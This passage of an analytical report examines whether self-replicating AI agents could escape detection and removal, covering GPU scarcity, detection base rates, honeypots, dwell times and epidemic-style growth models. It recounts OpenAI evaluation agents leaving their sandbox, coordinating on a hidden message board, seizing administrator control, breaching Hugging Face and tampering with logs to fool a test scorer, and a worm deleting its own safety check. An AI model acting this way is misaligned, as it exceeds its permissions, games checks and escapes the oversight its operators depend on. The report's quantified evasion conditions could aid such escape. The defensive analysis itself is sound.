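Dependent copies can multiply on ordinary machines, but the population can survive on its own only if it keeps finding new machines that can host the model. The Toronto figures can be used to estimate roughly how common those machines would have to be. The worm used an average of two GPUs and made about 66 attempts per network in a week, or 33 per GPU. If every target had a suitable GPU, success rates of 34% for break-ins and 68.8% for installing a model would produce nearly eight new model hosts a week for each GPU in use.

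If defenders removed each model host after one week, at least one target in eight would need a suitable GPU for the population to replace its losses. Five of the 33 machines in the Toronto network were meant to have one, which is just enough. If hosts lasted ten weeks, about one target in 77 would be enough. On a real network, only GPU machines that the agent could break into would count towards these shares. The required share would be lower if the GPUs were faster, because each could support more attempts, or if the agent could identify GPU machines before attacking them.

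Scarcity also means defenders have fewer targets than the number of infected machines suggests. At ten copies per GPU, 2,000 model hosts with one GPU each could support 20,000 dependent copies. If defenders removed all 2,000 hosts, the copies would stop working unless they found another model to query. If defenders removed half, each remaining GPU would have to serve twice as many copies, and each copy would work at about half the speed.

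Better small models would weaken this advantage because gaming computers and ordinary workstations could then host a copy. Defenders would have many more hosts to find, and more of them would be in homes, where few owners look for intruders.

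## Whether traffic and behaviour give the agent away

If suitable GPUs are scarce, most copies of an agent would be dependent copies. These transfer no large file and create no GPU load for anyone to notice, but they would still have to look for targets, log in to them and exchange text with a model. All of this can leave records, but the records belong to different people, some of whom never look at them.

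### Who can see the agent

The table lists the main signals that a spreading agent produces outside the machine it runs on.

| Signal | Who could see it | Where it would probably go unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning for machines | The network operator; owners of the scanned machines, if they keep logs | Home networks |
| Logins and failed logins | The target's owner; a cloud company, for accounts on its platform | Devices that keep no logs, or whose owners never read them |
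| Contacts between hijacked machines | The operator of the network that connects them | Copies in separate networks, where each operator sees only one end |
| Requests to a model on a hijacked or exposed server | The server's owner; network operators see the connection but usually not the text | Servers that nobody monitors |
| Calls to a commercial model | The model's provider, including the text | Attacks that divide the work among several providers |

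A commercial model provider can see the most of what an agent does because it can read the agent's instructions and plans as well as its commands. Anthropic could follow the 2025 espionage campaign across about 30 targets, while each target could see only the part aimed at it.

When an agent runs on an open-weight model, no company can read the prompts it sends. *OllamaDrama* (2026) describes a decoy that imitated an exposed model server with no access controls. Attackers connected and began sending prompts to its model. On a real server of this kind, only the owner could read such prompts.

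Contacts between copies can lead defenders from one copy to others. The Toronto copies reserved targets so that no two attacked the same machine, shared the passwords they found and passed their model queries along a chain. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 coordinated on an unsanctioned message board.

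### How much text a dependent copy sends

An agent exchanges little text with its model. Suppose it makes 300 model calls per target, in line with the hundreds that the Toronto worm made. If each call involves 10,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) at about four bytes per token, the total is 12 megabytes per target, about as much data as six seconds of 4K video.

At 66 attempts a week, the whole Toronto network would exchange about 800 megabytes of text with the model. Even if every query passed through five machines, the weekly total would be about four gigabytes, less than 1% of one night's backups in the earlier office example.

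Traffic volume alone is therefore a weak signal, and the pattern of contacts is more informative. A printer that exchanges text with a server hundreds of times and then tries to log in to the accounts department's computers is suspicious even if it sends little data, but someone has to know what the printer normally does to recognise this.

### What the Toronto worm left behind

The Toronto worm left several consistent traces. The software it installed on hijacked machines contacted the worm through unusual network ports, the numbered channels that programs use to communicate. The worm also automatically added its own login keys to machines and tried stolen passwords on one machine after another. Guan and colleagues suggest monitoring for all of these.

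They also say they deliberately left out concealment. The worm had no instructions or tools for covering its tracks, and it did not encrypt its communications or try to hide its use of computing power. The network also had no defenders, so the experiment can't show how soon a security team would have noticed this worm, or whether a more secretive one would have escaped notice.

Guan and colleagues attribute the traces to how they built the prototype, and expect that a future attacker could use the same model to plan evasion. That is plausible, but they did not test it. Some traces would be harder to remove than others. An attacker could choose a different port, but a copy that relies on a model hosted elsewhere must contact it to work, and every copy must contact new machines to spread.

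### Why most alerts are false

Harmless activity often resembles an attack. Administrators scan their own networks, backup programs log in to many machines, and more and more companies run their own AI agents. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* reports that AI-driven traffic on one security company's platform tripled in a year.

Suppose one session in 100,000 is malicious, and a detector catches 99% of malicious sessions but raises a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless ones. In ten million sessions, it would catch 99 of the 100 malicious ones and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alert in 100 would be real.

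The false-alarm rate matters more here than the share of attacks the detector catches. A detector that caught only half the malicious sessions but raised false alarms on 0.001% of harmless ones would produce 50 real alerts and about 100 false ones. Requiring two different warning signs before an alert can also reduce false alarms, provided harmless activity rarely produces both. An administrator who scans a network and then logs in to many machines might well produce both.

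Real security teams face a similar problem. *Detecting Offensive Cyber Agents* (Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon et al., 2026), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites a study in which security operations centres received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and left 67% of them unreviewed. Another study found that as many as 99% of alerts in some environments were false.

Detectors raise fewer false alarms on machines that do only one job. A camera, for example, has no reason to log in to other machines, so a detector can flag every attempt. But in industrial control systems, which run plants such as waterworks, the same alert can come from an attack, a faulty machine or normal variation in the process. In a survey cited by Mittelsteadt and colleagues, only 26% of practitioners rated their detection of threats to such systems as highly effective.

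### How the risk of discovery accumulates

Base rates favour the agent, but its cumulative risk of discovery grows with each action. If each action carries an independent 0.5% risk of discovery, the agent has a 50% chance of being discovered within about 140 actions, and its chance of staying unseen through 1,000 actions is 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7%.

The 0.5% has to be the risk per action that someone recognises the agent, so unread alerts do not count. If each action has a 0.5% chance of causing an alert but analysts read only a third of alerts, the risk per action falls to about 0.17%. The agent's chance of staying unrecognised through 1,000 actions then rises to about 19%. That chance is higher still if analysts dismiss some real alerts because nearly all the others were false.

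The calculation also assumes that every action gives defenders a new chance to detect the agent. On a network that nobody monitors, taking more actions doesn't raise the risk of detection. If half of all networks were unmonitored and the other half carried the 0.5% risk per action, about half the agents would remain undetected after 1,000 actions.

Whether a population can grow depends on how many actions a copy needs to produce a successor. The Toronto worm's harness used at least five model calls for most actions, with separate calls to plan the action, check the plan, carry it out, summarise the result and judge progress. At 300 calls per target, an attempt would take about 60 actions. About 30% of attempts produced a new copy, so each new copy would take about 200 actions.

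If each action carried a 0.5% risk of discovery, defenders would find a copy after 200 actions on average, by which time it would have made about one successor. If they removed every copy they found, the population would at best hold steady. At a risk of 0.17%, each copy would make about three successors before discovery, and the population would grow. By these rough figures, the same agent, setting off the same alerts, could spread or die out depending on how many alerts people read.

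### Why agents may be harder to detect than worms

Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect attacks by AI agents to be much harder to detect than conventional ones, partly because agents can adapt. Once defenders identify an ordinary worm, they can search for the same code everywhere, but an agent can write new commands for each target. In 2025, Google documented an early example, PROMPTFLUX, malware designed to use Google's Gemini model to rewrite its entire code every hour. Agents may also blend in with the authorised AI agents that companies use for similar work.

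The report also predicts that attackers will divide their work among several models and companies, so that no single provider sees enough to recognise an attack. One campaign against the Mexican government used both Claude and GPT-4.1. Dividing the work matters less for an agent that hosts its own model, because it has no model provider.

The third difficulty is scale. Security teams can usually pick out the few sophisticated attacks from the many crude ones and investigate those few more carefully. If agents made sophisticated attacks common, there could be too many to investigate this carefully. But when a self-replicating agent attacks many organisations at once, more people have a chance to discover it, and one organisation's discovery can help the others if they hear about it in time.

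The expected detection gap is a forecast. Mittelsteadt and colleagues themselves say that research on how such agents behave, and on the traces they leave, is almost entirely lacking. Their proposed response, which they call detection-in-depth, combines three layers because they think no single one will be enough:

- Identity: AI agents would carry verifiable identifiers, starting with those that deal with critical infrastructure such as hospitals and banks.
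- Environment: organisations would watch what happens inside their own systems, set up decoys and use AI to help sort alerts.
- Information sharing: an international exchange would combine signals from model providers, cloud companies and others, to find attacks that look harmless from any one position.

The first layer would rarely identify a self-replicating agent directly. The report acknowledges that agents running on an attacker's own model will mostly carry no identifier, and that an identifier can't show whether someone has hijacked a legitimate agent. The layer's main benefit would be fewer false alarms. If identifiers let defenders rule out 90% of the false alarms in the earlier example, about one alert in 11 would be real instead of one in 100.

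Information sharing could help more against a population of agents spread thinly over many networks, where each owner sees only one or two odd events. But owners of household devices would have little to share, because they don't collect the signals. Internet providers and device makers are better placed to collect them.

The report also cites modelling in which even modest improvements in detection sharply reduce attackers' chances of success. In the accumulation example, tripling the risk of detection per action from 0.17% to 0.5% likewise cuts the chance of staying unseen through 1,000 actions from about 19% to less than 1%.

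### Decoys for AI attackers

A honeypot is a decoy machine that defenders set up to attract attackers. It has no legitimate users, so nearly every contact is suspicious, and the base-rate problem largely disappears. However, a honeypot detects only the attackers that find it.

A population that spreads at random would eventually reach a honeypot, a decoy machine set up to detect intruders. If one machine in 1,000 were a decoy, a copy that tried 50 machines would have about a 5% chance of reaching one. Among a hundred such copies, the chance that at least one would reach a decoy is more than 99%. Honeypots are therefore better at revealing that a population exists than at finding each copy.

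Defenders would still have to distinguish an AI agent from the ordinary bots that contact honeypots millions of times. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) describes how Palisade tried to do this. Palisade placed instructions in the text that its decoy server displayed to attackers. A language model might follow them, but an ordinary bot wouldn't understand them and a person would be unlikely to obey. Palisade also measured response times, since an agent usually replies faster than a person.

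In about three months, the decoys recorded 8,130,731 attacks and eight potential AI agents. The post *Hunting for AI Hackers* puts AI agents at about 0.0001% of attacks and stresses that the sample covers only a small part of internet traffic. Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* dashboard later showed 16,629,593 interactions and 14 potential agents, which had followed the planted instructions. Three of these also passed the timing test, so the project counts them as confirmed. Mittelsteadt and colleagues report that the total had passed 21 million attempts by early 2026, with no change in the number of agents.

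These counts are weak evidence that AI attackers are rare. The method misses any agent that ignores the planted instructions, and developers increasingly train models to ignore such instructions. The decoys also mostly attracted indiscriminate scanning of low-value targets, whereas an attacker might prefer to use an agent for targeted attacks.

Many attackers may also leave too little behaviour to study. For *Ghost Without Shell*, Valeros, Sladić and Garcia (2026) ran eleven decoy servers for 15 days and recorded 177,622 sessions in which an attacker logged in. The attacker never opened an interactive session in 99.23% of them, leaving about 1,400 where a decoy could try to draw the attacker into a longer exchange.

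Newer decoys rely less on tricking the model. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built services that an agent can use only by revealing information about itself. One offers login keys, but first requires the agent to name its model and write short explanations of its actions. A program then compares the writing with samples from known models. Other tests identify the harness, for instance by delaying a reply to see how long the harness waits.

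The system picked the correct model out of 15 about 90% of the time and the correct harness out of four in 92% of runs. When the researchers told six models to give a false name, the stated names became unreliable, but the models' writing still helped to identify them.

This result weakens the argument from adaptation, because an agent can change its commands for every target and still show its model's recognisable style. Copies of a self-replicating agent would normally share one model and one harness, so defenders might connect incidents in different networks to the same population. But Pasquini and colleagues tested agents they had launched themselves, and the program could only choose among models it already knew. Harmless agents may also use the same model, so a match is most informative on a decoy system, which harmless agents have no reason to access.

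Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest placing decoys that resemble what a self-sustaining agent would need, such as GPU clusters, cloud passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. They say these could provide one of the few early warnings of an agent operating outside human control. Defenders don't yet know how to distinguish such an agent from one working for a criminal, but finding either would be a reason to look for more copies.

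### Adaptation by attackers and defenders

Attackers also adapt to decoys, known as honeypots. *SoK* (2025), a survey of honeypots and language models, dates the first documented case to 2004, when a researcher found spammers testing for honeypots. The survey also describes a search that found more than 21,000 honeypots on the internet by looking for known signs of common honeypot software.

AI agents can recognise these signs if told what to look for. Pasquini and colleagues cite a hacking agent that identified open-source honeypots in 97% of cases when its prompt described the signs, but in only 19% when it didn't. The 97% figure applies to widely used software with known weaknesses, so it may not apply to custom decoys.

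Knowing that decoys exist is often not enough to avoid them. In the largest study that Mittelsteadt and colleagues found, all 120 professional attackers interacted with decoys on a test network, including those who had been warned about them. Prinos, Brush and Denton (2026), in *Hacking the Hackers*, compared 10,962 decisions by 21 AI models with those of 47 human professionals and concluded that deception still works on AI, though for different reasons than it works on humans. All three work for the security company Horizon3.ai, and the paper is aimed at potential customers as well as researchers.

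Caution also makes it harder for a self-replicating agent to spread. A machine with an obvious weakness may be a decoy, but it may also be a real target, so an agent that avoids every suspiciously easy machine will miss some it could have used. An agent that acts less often to attract less attention takes longer to produce each copy. Either kind of caution could push the reproduction number below one, even if defenders never find the agent.

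Defenders can also use AI. *Honeyval* (2026) tested honeypots that use a language model to generate their replies. These honeypots kept most hacking agents occupied for longer than a conventional honeypot did, which gives defenders more behaviour to study. On average, the honeypots also cost less to run than the agents attacking them.

AI can also help with the backlog of alerts. In a controlled test cited by Mittelsteadt and colleagues, analysts with AI assistance completed investigations 45–61% faster, and more accurately, than analysts without it. If that means 45–61% less time per alert, a team that now reads a third of its alerts could read 60–85% of them. In the earlier example, a copy would then produce between one and two successors before discovery, instead of about three.

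In CyberAlly, a simulated security exercise, an AI assistant trained on two years of incidents halved the number of alerts that people had to review, and the average response time fell from eight hours to 90 minutes. Mittelsteadt and colleagues caution that independent evaluations in working security teams remain scarce. An AI system that reads alerts may also read text the attacker wrote and follow instructions hidden in it.

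None of these studies tested whether a security team using AI could detect an agent that was trying to stay hidden, so they don't show which side gains more as models improve.

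## How long unauthorised agent activity has gone unnoticed

Records of real intrusions give a rough idea of how long an agent could go unnoticed. Records of human intruders go back more than a decade. The record for AI agents is much shorter, but it includes unusually detailed dates for an incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026.

### Human intruders

Dwell time is the time between an intruder's first access and the intrusion's discovery. *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), from Google's security firm Mandiant, puts the median for 2025 at 14 days, up from 11 in 2024. Mandiant bases the figure on the targeted attacks it investigated that year. The sample therefore leans towards organisations that hire outside investigators, and it provides little evidence of how long intrusions go unnoticed on television boxes or home routers.

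The median time that intruders went unnoticed fell from 146 days in 2015 to 10 in 2023, according to Fixed Intel, a security news site. Better monitoring probably explains part of the fall, but ransomware may explain some of it too, because extortionists have to tell their victims about the attack to get paid. In 2025, 52% of the organisations in Mandiant's sample found the first evidence themselves, 34% heard from an outside body and 14% heard from the attacker. In ransomware cases, the attacker was the first to tell the victim 44% of the time.

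A self-replicating agent would not reveal itself with a ransom note, so the overall median may understate how long it would go unnoticed. Espionage is a closer comparison in this respect, with a median of 122 days. The median was the same for cases involving North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs under false identities. But unlike a replicating agent, which has to keep spreading, a spy can stay inactive after getting in.

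Some intruders go unnoticed for much longer. Mandiant reports an average of 393 days for cases involving BRICKSTORM, a program that gives attackers lasting access to a system. Many organisations keep their logs for only 90 days, so the record of how such an intruder got in is gone by the time they discover it. Investigators may then be unable to tell when it arrived, and could underestimate how long it was there.

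These long-lived cases affect the reproduction number more than the median does. Suppose a copy makes a new copy every five days and defenders remove it as soon as they find it. A copy that lasts 14 days makes about three new copies. If nine in ten copies last 14 days and one in ten lasts 393, the average lifetime is 52 days, and the average copy makes about ten new copies. So a defence that quickly catches nine in ten copies could still fail to stop the spread.

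However, an agent could not bring its own model to many of the places where spies stay undetected longest. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) says that espionage groups favour network equipment such as routers, which typically lacks the monitoring software that runs on ordinary computers. This equipment also has very little storage. A dependent copy might fit on it, but the model would have to run on another machine, where someone might find it sooner.

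### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it did not intend to release, could exploit software flaws. The company meant the agents to work without internet access, but some got online and broke into Hugging Face, a public site for AI models, to look for answers to the test.

Many of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, 93% came from this group.

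The agents' unauthorised activity had begun months earlier. On 20 April, an agent wrote a stray file to an internal service that supplied the test machines with software. On 12 May, another agent left a note on the service asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the service gradually became a message board. By 26 May, agents had used the service to reach the internet.

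OpenAI had several chances to notice the unauthorised activity. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and some cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Staff traced the scanning to the evaluation and saw that agents were using the service to exchange messages, but advised that the run did not have to stop.

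Agents had taken administrator control of the service the day before that alert. OpenAI discovered this on 5 July, after heavy agent traffic made the service unavailable. It rebuilt the service and resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet by the next day.

Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers (the programs that process users' datasets) and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied datasets containing solutions to the tests. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the break-in on 16 July and attributed it to an autonomous AI system, but the company did not yet know which model had carried it out.

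The next day, OpenAI still did not know that its agents were responsible, and it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate unusual activity in its research network, and on 20 July it found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials after the attack, and its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

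The table separates the main events because each has its own delay.

| What the agents did | When | When the affected organisation noticed | When OpenAI noticed | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanged messages through OpenAI's software service | From 12 May | Same as OpenAI | Partly around 26 May and on 27 June; full significance after 19 July | 26 August |
| Probed Hugging Face through two users' accounts | From 13 May | No public date | Partly by August; an outside researcher found more | Partly on 26 August, the rest later |
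| Took administrator control of the software service | 26 June | Same as OpenAI | 5 July | 26 August |
| Took over an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running | 9 July | No public date | By 28 July | 28 July |
| Stored files in another user's account on an unnamed service | From 9 July | No public date | By 20 July | By 26 August |
| Broke into Hugging Face's production systems | 11–13 July | By 13 July | 20 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July |

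OpenAI's delay depends on where the count starts. OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack nine days after the break-in began, 55 days after agents first reached the internet through the software service, and 91 days after the first stray file. OpenAI therefore took nine days to notice a serious attack on another company, but much longer to understand a pattern whose early signs looked minor.

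### What gave the agents away

Hugging Face found the intrusion with help from a language model that sorts the signals from its security tools. It says the connection between several signals exposed the attack. According to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), the IT firm noze's summary of Hugging Face's later report, several tools had produced warnings during the attack, but nobody had connected them or raised their priority as they should have. Both accounts can be true if Hugging Face connected the signals late.

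The attack also fell on a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious warning reaches staff within minutes on any day, which suggests that the warning about this attack did not reach anyone that quickly. The break-in lasted about two and a half days, from the first confirmed leak of data to the agents' last recorded action. That is short by the standards of Mandiant's sample, but Hugging Face is a technology company with its own security staff and AI tools.

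At OpenAI, agents were detected through their effects on other systems. The scanning, the overloaded service and unusual account activity each led to a separate alert. The overload is a real example of a crashed service leading staff to an intruder, which could not happen on the undefended Toronto network.

OpenAI operated the models, so it was in the best position to notice. It had access to the agents' commands and written reasoning, but this was of little use while nobody was checking them for this behaviour. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. By contrast, Anthropic noticed the 2025 espionage campaign, which used a commercial product that Anthropic monitors for misuse.

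OpenAI had also switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. After the incident, it tested having a second model review an agent's riskier actions. In preliminary experiments, the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run that OpenAI checked. This may overstate the reviewer's performance, because OpenAI tested it on behaviour the company already knew about, but it suggests that the long delay in detection resulted partly from OpenAI's choice of what to monitor.

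Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, discovered some of the earliest activity. He found evidence that OpenAI's agents had hijacked two Hugging Face accounts and used them to send oddly formatted files to Hugging Face's servers from 13 May. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that the activity appeared to go beyond what OpenAI had described in August. Researchers who reviewed the evidence said it looked like an attempt to map the network, but they saw no sign that it had led to a breach.

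Outside researchers have also linked OpenAI's agents to activity on a dormant German wiki and on RubyGems, a public repository of software packages. OpenAI acknowledged some of these incidents only after others had reported them, so its own investigation, which had access to the agents' records and help from outside security experts, had not made every incident public. An agent could easily go unnoticed on a dormant website because few people are likely to be using it.

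### What the delays imply for a self-replicating agent

The incident shows that AI agents can act outside their limits for weeks, even on their operator's own computers. It is much weaker evidence that a population of self-replicating agents could last that long, because OpenAI supplied most of what such a population would have to find for itself.

Computing power is the largest difference. The agents' models ran on OpenAI's hardware, so no agent had to find a GPU, transfer weights or get a model running. An agent that failed or ran out of time also did not have to create a successor, because OpenAI kept starting new test runs with fresh agents that had access to the same message board.

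On the hijacked machines at Hugging Face, the agents installed a small program that collected commands and returned the results. According to noze, they set it up on eleven machines as a group that could restart itself. The group was more like a small botnet than a population of agents, because the machines held no copies of the agent and would have received no new plans without the models at OpenAI.

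Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, asks how the incident differs from the Morris worm of 1988, which was also an experiment that escaped. For replication, the difference is that the Morris worm carried everything it needed to copy itself, while the OpenAI agents did not take their models with them.

A self-replicating agent that runs an open-weight model on stolen hardware has no operator who could notice it, so OpenAI's delay of nine days or three months has no equivalent. The relevant delay is how long the owners of the hijacked machines take to notice, and Hugging Face noticed within about two and a half days. If an agent made one new copy every five days, a copy that lasted two and a half days would leave half a successor on average, and the population would shrink. If copies lasted 14 days, the median in Mandiant's sample, the population would grow.

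Speed could reverse the first result. According to the noze summary, the agents took about 12,700 actions from 11 July until Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. If Hugging Face recognised the attack only at the end, the average risk of discovery was about 0.008% per action, far below the 0.5% in the earlier example. The risk was higher if Hugging Face recognised the attack sooner. Many of these actions were single commands, so they are not directly comparable with the Toronto worm's actions.

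Still, judging by this figure, discovery seems to depend on time as well as on activity. Hugging Face needed time to connect the warnings, and the agents took thousands of actions in the meantime. Most of those actions failed (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*), but a fast agent can fail many times and still succeed before anyone reacts. An agent running slowly on a group of television boxes would do much less in the same two and a half days, although the owners would probably take far longer to notice it.

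It is less clear how much the agents tried to hide. Wijk and colleagues, who spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour, found that the agents had tried to tamper with logs so that the test's automatic scorer would accept their cheating. OpenAI found little evidence that the agents were trying to mislead human reviewers, and says that none of the tampering it observed changed the records its monitors use. An agent that put more effort into hiding from people might have lasted longer, but it would have had less time for the task.

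Investigators could reconstruct what had happened because records survived. Hugging Face recovered more than 17,000 of the agents' actions, and OpenAI searched the written reasoning from millions of test and training runs. Investigators would have much less evidence if an agent ran its own model on machines scattered across homes and small companies. They might find one copy and be unable to tell when it had arrived or where it had gone next.

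OpenAI reports that on 19 July, agents running a different model found material that earlier agents had stolen and left in the software service, and used it to regain administrator access. No agent had survived from one attack to the next. As in AISI's July test runs, later agents benefited from what earlier ones had left behind, which would make a population less dependent on any one copy surviving.

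### Cases that nobody has discovered

A median discovery time covers only the intrusions that were discovered. Suppose 100 agents get into networks and defenders eventually find 60 of them, half of those within 14 days. The published median would be 14 days, but 70 of the 100 agents would still be undetected at that point. If defenders found only 40 agents and never found the other 60, the median could still be 14 days.

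New threats add a second distortion, because the intrusions that take longest to find have not been found yet. Suppose agents begin breaking into networks in April at a steady rate, and defenders find half of the intrusions after ten days and the other half after 300. By October, a list of known cases would include nearly all of the quickly found intrusions and none of the others, so every delay on the list would be ten days. The 2026 cases have this problem, since an intrusion that takes a year to find cannot appear among them yet.

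The record probably also omits the quickest discoveries, which would make detection look slower than it is, because a company that stops an agent within minutes has little reason to publish a report or hire Mandiant. AISI's rapid response to an alarm during its July test runs, for example, might never have become public if other agents in the same exercise had not targeted outsiders.

The number of known cases also depends on how hard people look. Much of what is now known about OpenAI's agents came to light after the company admitted its role in July, when investigators and outside researchers knew which kinds of traces to look for. The growing list shows that the first public account was incomplete and that the absence of a report in May was poor evidence that nothing was happening. It does not necessarily mean that incidents were becoming more frequent.

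None of this is evidence that an undiscovered population of self-replicating agents exists. Defenders could have recorded the same incidents whether there was no such population or a well-hidden one. Telling which is true would also require an estimate of how many cases defenders miss, which discovery times alone can't provide.

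## Whether detection leads to removal

If the owner of a hijacked machine finds a copy of an agent and wipes the disk, the population loses one copy. The owner may take it for ordinary malware and tell nobody. Before anyone can act against the whole population, someone has to recognise that copies found in different places belong together. Defenders then have to find and remove the remaining copies, and the detectability objection holds only if they succeed.

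Hugging Face noticed the July break-in about a week before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. OpenAI could then switch them off, but nobody would have that control over copies of a self-replicating agent on machines with thousands of different owners.

A single coordinated sweep is unlikely to remove every copy. If it has a 99% chance of finding and removing each of 1,000 copies, it will miss ten on average, and the chance that it misses none is less than one in 20,000 (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004). But defenders can still eliminate every copy over time if they keep removing copies faster than new ones appear.

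### A model of growth and removal

Let b be the number of new copies that each copy makes per day, and d the rate at which defenders remove copies, as a share of the population per day. The number of copies, N, then changes at the rate

dN/dt = (b − d)N

The population grows exponentially if b is larger than d and shrinks if b is smaller. An average copy lasts 1/d days, so it makes b/d new copies before it is removed. This ratio, b/d, is the reproduction number.

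Suppose each copy makes a new copy every 10 days. If defenders take 14 days on average to remove a copy, the reproduction number is 1.4 and the population doubles about every 24 days. If they take 7 days, the reproduction number is 0.7 and the population halves about every 16 days.

The 14-day removal time could apply before anyone has recognised the population, and the seven-day time after defenders have published what to look for. One copy would then grow to about 950 in the eight months before discovery, and defenders would need about five more months to reduce the population to one. If they relaxed when ten copies were left, and removal again took 14 days, the population would return to 950 about five months later.

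A small population of agents can die out by chance even when copying is faster than removal. If copying and removal happen at random, a population that starts with one copy dies out with probability d/b, about 71% in the example. With ten copies the probability falls to about 3%, because all ten lines of descent have to die out. Many outbreaks would therefore end before anyone noticed them, but ten copies that survived a large sweep would very probably rebuild the population unless removal stayed fast.

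### Limited hosts, patches and reinfection

In the equation, a growing population never stops growing, but an agent that hosts its own model will run out of suitable machines. If copies choose at random among K suitable machines, a growing share of attempts reach machines that already host a copy, and the population levels off at K(1 − d/b). With a reproduction number of 1.4, that is 29% of the suitable machines, or about 660 of the 2,300 in the earlier rough estimate. Cutting the average removal time from 14 days to 11 would lower the level to about 210, and any average below ten days would eventually eliminate the population.

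This result assumes that owners remove the copy but leave the weakness open, so the same machine can host another copy later. If they also fix the weakness, the population has fewer machines left to infect as it spreads. In the standard epidemic model, where each machine can be infected only once, a population with a reproduction number of 1.4 eventually reaches about half of the suitable machines and then dies out. The real outcome is probably between these two cases, because new vulnerable machines keep appearing and an agent may find a second weakness on a machine whose owner has fixed the first.

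A security update can close the same weakness on thousands of machines within days, though one update would be less effective at shutting out copies that had entered through many different weaknesses. An update usually doesn't remove a copy that is already on a machine, but a removal tool can. If a removal campaign eliminated 90% of copies at once, the growing population in the example would recover in about 81 days, provided it still had enough hosts.

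The equation also treats all machines alike. Suppose copies on company computers last seven days and make a new copy every ten, while copies on home computers last 100 days and make a new copy every 40. The company copies have a reproduction number of 0.7 and would die out on their own. The home copies spread more slowly, but their reproduction number is 2.5, and they would double about every 46 days. Company security teams could then remove every copy they found while the population kept growing on home computers and spreading back to company machines.

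### How earlier worms and botnets ended

Slammer, a worm that attacked Microsoft's database software in January 2003, spread too fast for any human response, Paxson, Savage and colleagues concluded in a journal article on the worm. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first, and that the worm reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. According to Paxson and Moore, in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm*, its first 40 seconds or so match a simple model in which infected machines contact random addresses at a constant rate, which is the growth equation with a removal rate of practically zero.

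Slammer stopped growing because it ran out of vulnerable machines. It existed only in working memory, so restarting a machine removed it, but a machine without Microsoft's patch could be reinfected within minutes. Network operators had to block its traffic while owners installed the patch, which had been available for six months.

The Conficker worm remained on many machines for years after security specialists had detected and understood it. It appeared in November 2008 and infected millions of Windows computers, although Microsoft had already released a patch for the flaw it used. An industry group soon took over or blocked most of the web addresses from which infected machines fetched instructions, which left the botnet of little use to its creators. But roughly a million machines were still infected six years later, because removing the worm was up to their owners, many of whom didn't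 know about the infection.

Some malware has ended abruptly because it contained a kill switch, a built-in way to turn it off. In May 2017, a researcher registered a web address he had found in the code of WannaCry, a worm that encrypted files for ransom. Each copy tried to contact the address before doing anything else and shut down if it got an answer, so the registration stopped most of the outbreak. In 2023, someone with control of Mozi, a botnet of routers and video recorders, sent an update that disabled it.

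In January 2021, police from eight countries shut down Emotet, a botnet that criminals used to deliver other malware, by taking over the servers that controlled it. In April, they used those servers to delete Emotet from infected computers. By November, criminals had begun to rebuild it with the help of another botnet.

### Which lessons apply to agents that need GPUs

A self-replicating agent would spread much more slowly than Slammer. That worm was 404 bytes and fit in a single packet of data, while even a compressed model with 27 billion parameters is about 33 million times as large. If the number of copies doubled every three days, roughly as Zhou and Freeman expect on household devices, one copy would take about seven weeks to become 75,000, which is roughly the number of machines Slammer infected. That would give people time to respond, provided they know that something is spreading.

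Conficker is a more worrying precedent because it survived on neglected machines, where an agent would also last longest. But a computer with Conficker could run much as before, so its owner had little reason to act. A model that fills most of a GPU's memory is harder to ignore on a machine that someone is using. Copies that rely on a model running elsewhere are more like Conficker, since they put little load on the machine. These copies would stop working as agents if defenders cut them off from every model, but the number of infected machines could stay high for years afterward.

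A kill switch works only if the malware doesn't disable it. The Toronto worm, for example, deleted a safety check from its own code. A switch that the agent can't access would be safer, but developers also have to prevent an adversary from finding it and using it to sabotage or take over the system. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that AI companies are already building emergency brakes, but researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. Criminals who released an agent on purpose might not include a switch.

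The police could delete Emotet because infected computers accepted orders from its servers. Agents that each host their own model need no such servers, so defenders who seized one copy might have no way to delete the others. An agent that can switch between suppliers of commercial models, or fall back on an open-weight model, will also survive a ban by any one company. Falling back on an open-weight model might make it less capable, because these models have tended to be worse at long tasks.

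Emotet's return depended on people who still had a working botnet and a financial reason to rebuild. Self-replicating agents would not need those people, but at least one copy with a working model would have to survive, find new hosts and keep itself running without help.

### Paying for computing power

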